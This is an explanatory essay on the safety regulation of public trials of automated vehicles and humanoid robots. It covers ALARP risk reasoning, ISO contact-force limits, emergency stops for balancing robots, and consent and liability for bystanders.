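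BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* covers only trials with an operator inside the vehicle who can intervene immediately. A team with a remote operator could satisfy the government's code but would need further arguments, for instance about what happens when the radio link fails.

According to TRL's *Trialling organisation guidance*, the team has to show local authorities, landowners and insurers that it has reduced the risk to "as low as reasonably practicable". In British law, this means adopting every safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a second operator would cost £20,000 and halve the risk of a death during the trial. British authorities value preventing a death at roughly £2 million. If the risk without the second operator is 1 in 100, the benefit is £10,000, and the team should hire the operator.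 If the risk is 1 in 10,000, the benefit is £100, and the team can reasonably do without the operator.

The team doesn't know the risk before the trial. By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 such trials without a death to show that the risk is below 1 in 10,000. A safety case for a new vehicle therefore has to rely mostly on other evidence, such as low speeds, test-track results and proof that the operators stay alert. After the Tempe crash, a training certificate is not enough to prove alertness. In TRL's *SMLL Abridged Safety Case for automated public road trials London*, the developer of the driving software, StreetDrone, signs off the safety drivers' competence itself, which is less convincing than approval from an outside examiner.

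Pinsent Masons' *Driverless cars code strengthened* reports that the government set out what vehicles should record, including their speed, location and whether they were driving themselves, and recommended publishing an abridged safety case. Article 60, by contrast, doesn't require a provider to publish its test plan.

### How hard a robot may touch someone

Neither the AI Act nor the UK code specifies how hard a robot may bump into someone. The best-known limits are in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, which sets maximum forces and pressures for different parts of the body. For the chest, the limit is 140 newtons if the robot traps a person against something, and twice that for a brief impact from which the person can move away. The specification allows no such impacts on the head or face.

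It also explains how to turn a force limit into a speed limit. The body acts roughly like a spring of stiffness $k$, which has to absorb the energy of the collision. If the person has an effective mass $m_H$ and the robot $m_R$, then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2=\frac{F^2}{2k}\quad\Rightarrow\quad v=\frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}},\qquad \frac{1}{\mu}=\frac{1}{m_H}+\frac{1}{m_R}.$$

For the chest, the specification uses $k = 25{,}000$ N/m and $m_H = 40$ kg. Unitree's H1 humanoid weighs about 47 kg, which gives $\mu \approx 21.6$ kg. With $F = 280$ N, the speed limit is 0.38 m/s, about a quarter of normal walking speed. A humanoid that kept to this limit would be safe to bump into but would obstruct pedestrians on a station concourse.

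The limits are cautious in that they are based on the pressure at which pain begins, which is well below the pressure that causes injury. But the volunteers tested to find that pressure were healthy adults in a laboratory. The limits may be too high for a frail 85-year-old, and a small child's head is roughly level with an adult-sized robot's hands.

Several standards come close to covering a humanoid in a station, but none fits it well:

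| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/TS 15066 | Contact between people and industrial robots | Published in 2016; ISO included its content in ISO 10218-2 in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Personal-care robots, such as household helpers and robots that carry people | Published in 2014; ISO later began a revision to cover service robots more broadly |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance actively | Committee draft |

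BSI argued that ISO 25785-1 was needed because ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of mobile robots and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial settings. The draft of ISO 25785-1 applies only to workplaces that keep the public out, and ISO refers readers to ISO 13482 for other places. The draft also excludes extreme climates and robots steered entirely by remote control, so it wouldn't have covered the G1 at −47 °C in Altay or the humanoid that an employee steered across a road in Hangzhou. DIN, the German standards body, began a project in March 2026 to adopt the future standard.

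Of these documents, ISO 13482 is the best starting point for a station robot. The company would still have to assess the risk of a fall largely by itself, because the standard was published in 2014, when hardly anyone expected walking humanoids to be used in public.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

On 9 February 2025, several H1 robots appeared at a festival in Tianjin, China. A spectator held out a hand to one of them. According to Oddity Central's *Humanoid Robot Appears to Attack Crowd at Popular Chinese Festival*, the robot moved its arms erratically and rushed towards the crowd until security guards and an apparent supervisor pulled it back.

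The word "attack" in the headline isn't justified, because the video doesn't show what caused the movement. One possible cause is a stumble. A robot that is toppling forwards has to step forwards to catch itself, at least as far as

$$x = v\sqrt{l/g},$$

where $v$ is the speed of its centre of mass, $l$ the height of that centre and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 m/s and a height of 1 metre, the foot has to land 32 cm ahead. A few such steps in quick succession would look like a lunge.

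On most machines, an emergency stop cuts the power. A wheeled robot then brakes and stands still. A humanoid needs power to stay upright, so it falls. If we treat the H1 as a rigid rod of height $L = 1.8$ metres that tips over from its feet, a small lean doubles about every quarter of a second. All the energy comes from lowering the centre of mass by $L/2$, so the head hits the ground at

$$v=\sqrt{3gL}\approx 7.3 \text{ m/s}.$$

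This is 19 times the speed limit for contact with a person's chest. Real knees would buckle and soften the fall, but pressing the button in Tianjin could still have dropped 47 kg onto the spectators in front.

ISO's summary of the draft standard acknowledges that these robots may become unstable without power, but doesn't say how they should stop. One alternative to cutting power immediately is a controlled stop, an established option for industrial machines. The robot keeps its power, stops walking, crouches or kneels, and switches off only when it can no longer fall far. This is clearly better when a person has stepped in the way or the battery is low. But it relies on the robot's sensors and balance software, which may have failed. If a faulty balance program caused the lunge in Tianjin, the same program might not have been able to make the robot kneel.

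A separate, simpler controller could take over in that case. Engineers can also wire the motors to resist movement when the power goes off, so that the legs fold slowly. Both measures reduce the danger but can't guarantee that a robot caught mid-step will come down gently.

Keeping spectators at a distance is more dependable. Suppose a robot walks at 1.5 m/s, the operator takes one second to react, and the robot takes another second to slow steadily to a stop. It travels 2.25 metres, and if it then falls forwards it reaches another 1.8 metres. Spectators should therefore stand at least 4 metres away, which rules out handshakes. A barrier works for a festival show, but it would defeat the purpose of a trial in a station. There, the company could use a wheeled robot, which can give directions just as well, and keep the humanoid behind a barrier until someone has shown that it can stop safely.

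### Consent in a crowd

Teams testing robots in crowds, such as those in the California cafeteria and on the streets of Lausanne, have used notices, ethics review or permission from the authorities instead of individual consent. People disagree about whether this is enough.

Those who think it is acceptable to test robots among the public without each person's consent can point out that learner drivers don't need pedestrians' consent to use the road. People in cities constantly impose small risks on each other, and elected authorities decide which are acceptable. If every passer-by could veto a trial, nobody could test a robot in a real crowd, and it would first meet one after being sold. Medical research has a comparable exception, since US federal rules let an ethics board waive consent if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and the study would be impracticable without the waiver.

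Critics reply that a learner driver is a familiar risk, while the trial is meant to find out how risky a new robot is. A team can't assume that the risk is minimal, and a few runs without an injury don't prove that it is. This objection is strong for a fast or heavy robot but much weaker for a slow, light one, whose low weight and speed limit the harm it can do even if its software fails completely.

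Notices are a poor substitute for consent when people can't act on them. Commuters who dislike a robot still have to get to the platform, whereas diners can eat elsewhere. Blind people, small children and tourists may not be able to read the notice. Even people who come voluntarily may not know what they are accepting. The spectator in Tianjin chose to reach out to a robot, but presumably didn't expect it to rush forwards.

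Universities usually require ethics review, but a company that tests its own product often doesn't need it, and Article 60 of the EU AI Act only preserves reviews that other laws already require. Regulators also need accurate and complete information to decide whether to permit a public trial, and Cruise's omissions after the San Francisco collision show that they can't count on getting all of it.

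Trials can also be unfair. The company gains most from a successful trial, while members of the public bear part of the risk, and some bear more than others. A robot that blocks a ramp delays most passengers by two seconds but can leave a wheelchair user stuck in the road. An authority that weighs the average inconvenience against the benefits could approve a trial that is unacceptable to that passenger.

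On balance, a company testing a slow, light robot in the station doesn't need to ask every passer-by for consent, but a sign on the door isn't enough. The company should ask anyone the robot approaches or the team interviews. Everyone else should have a step-free route through the station that the robot never uses, which is the closest equivalent of the right to refuse. A body that can see the incident reports and stop the trial should issue the permit, which should require the company to publish those reports.

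The permit should also settle who pays if someone gets hurt. The AI Act leaves this to existing liability law. The EU's strict product liability, which doesn't require an injured person to prove fault, covers products that a manufacturer has put on the market or into service, and a robot on trial may not meet either condition. A bystander might then have to prove that the company was careless, using records that only the company has. The authority could require the company to compensate injured bystanders without proof of fault. Insurance for this should be cheap if the robot is as safe as its makers claim.
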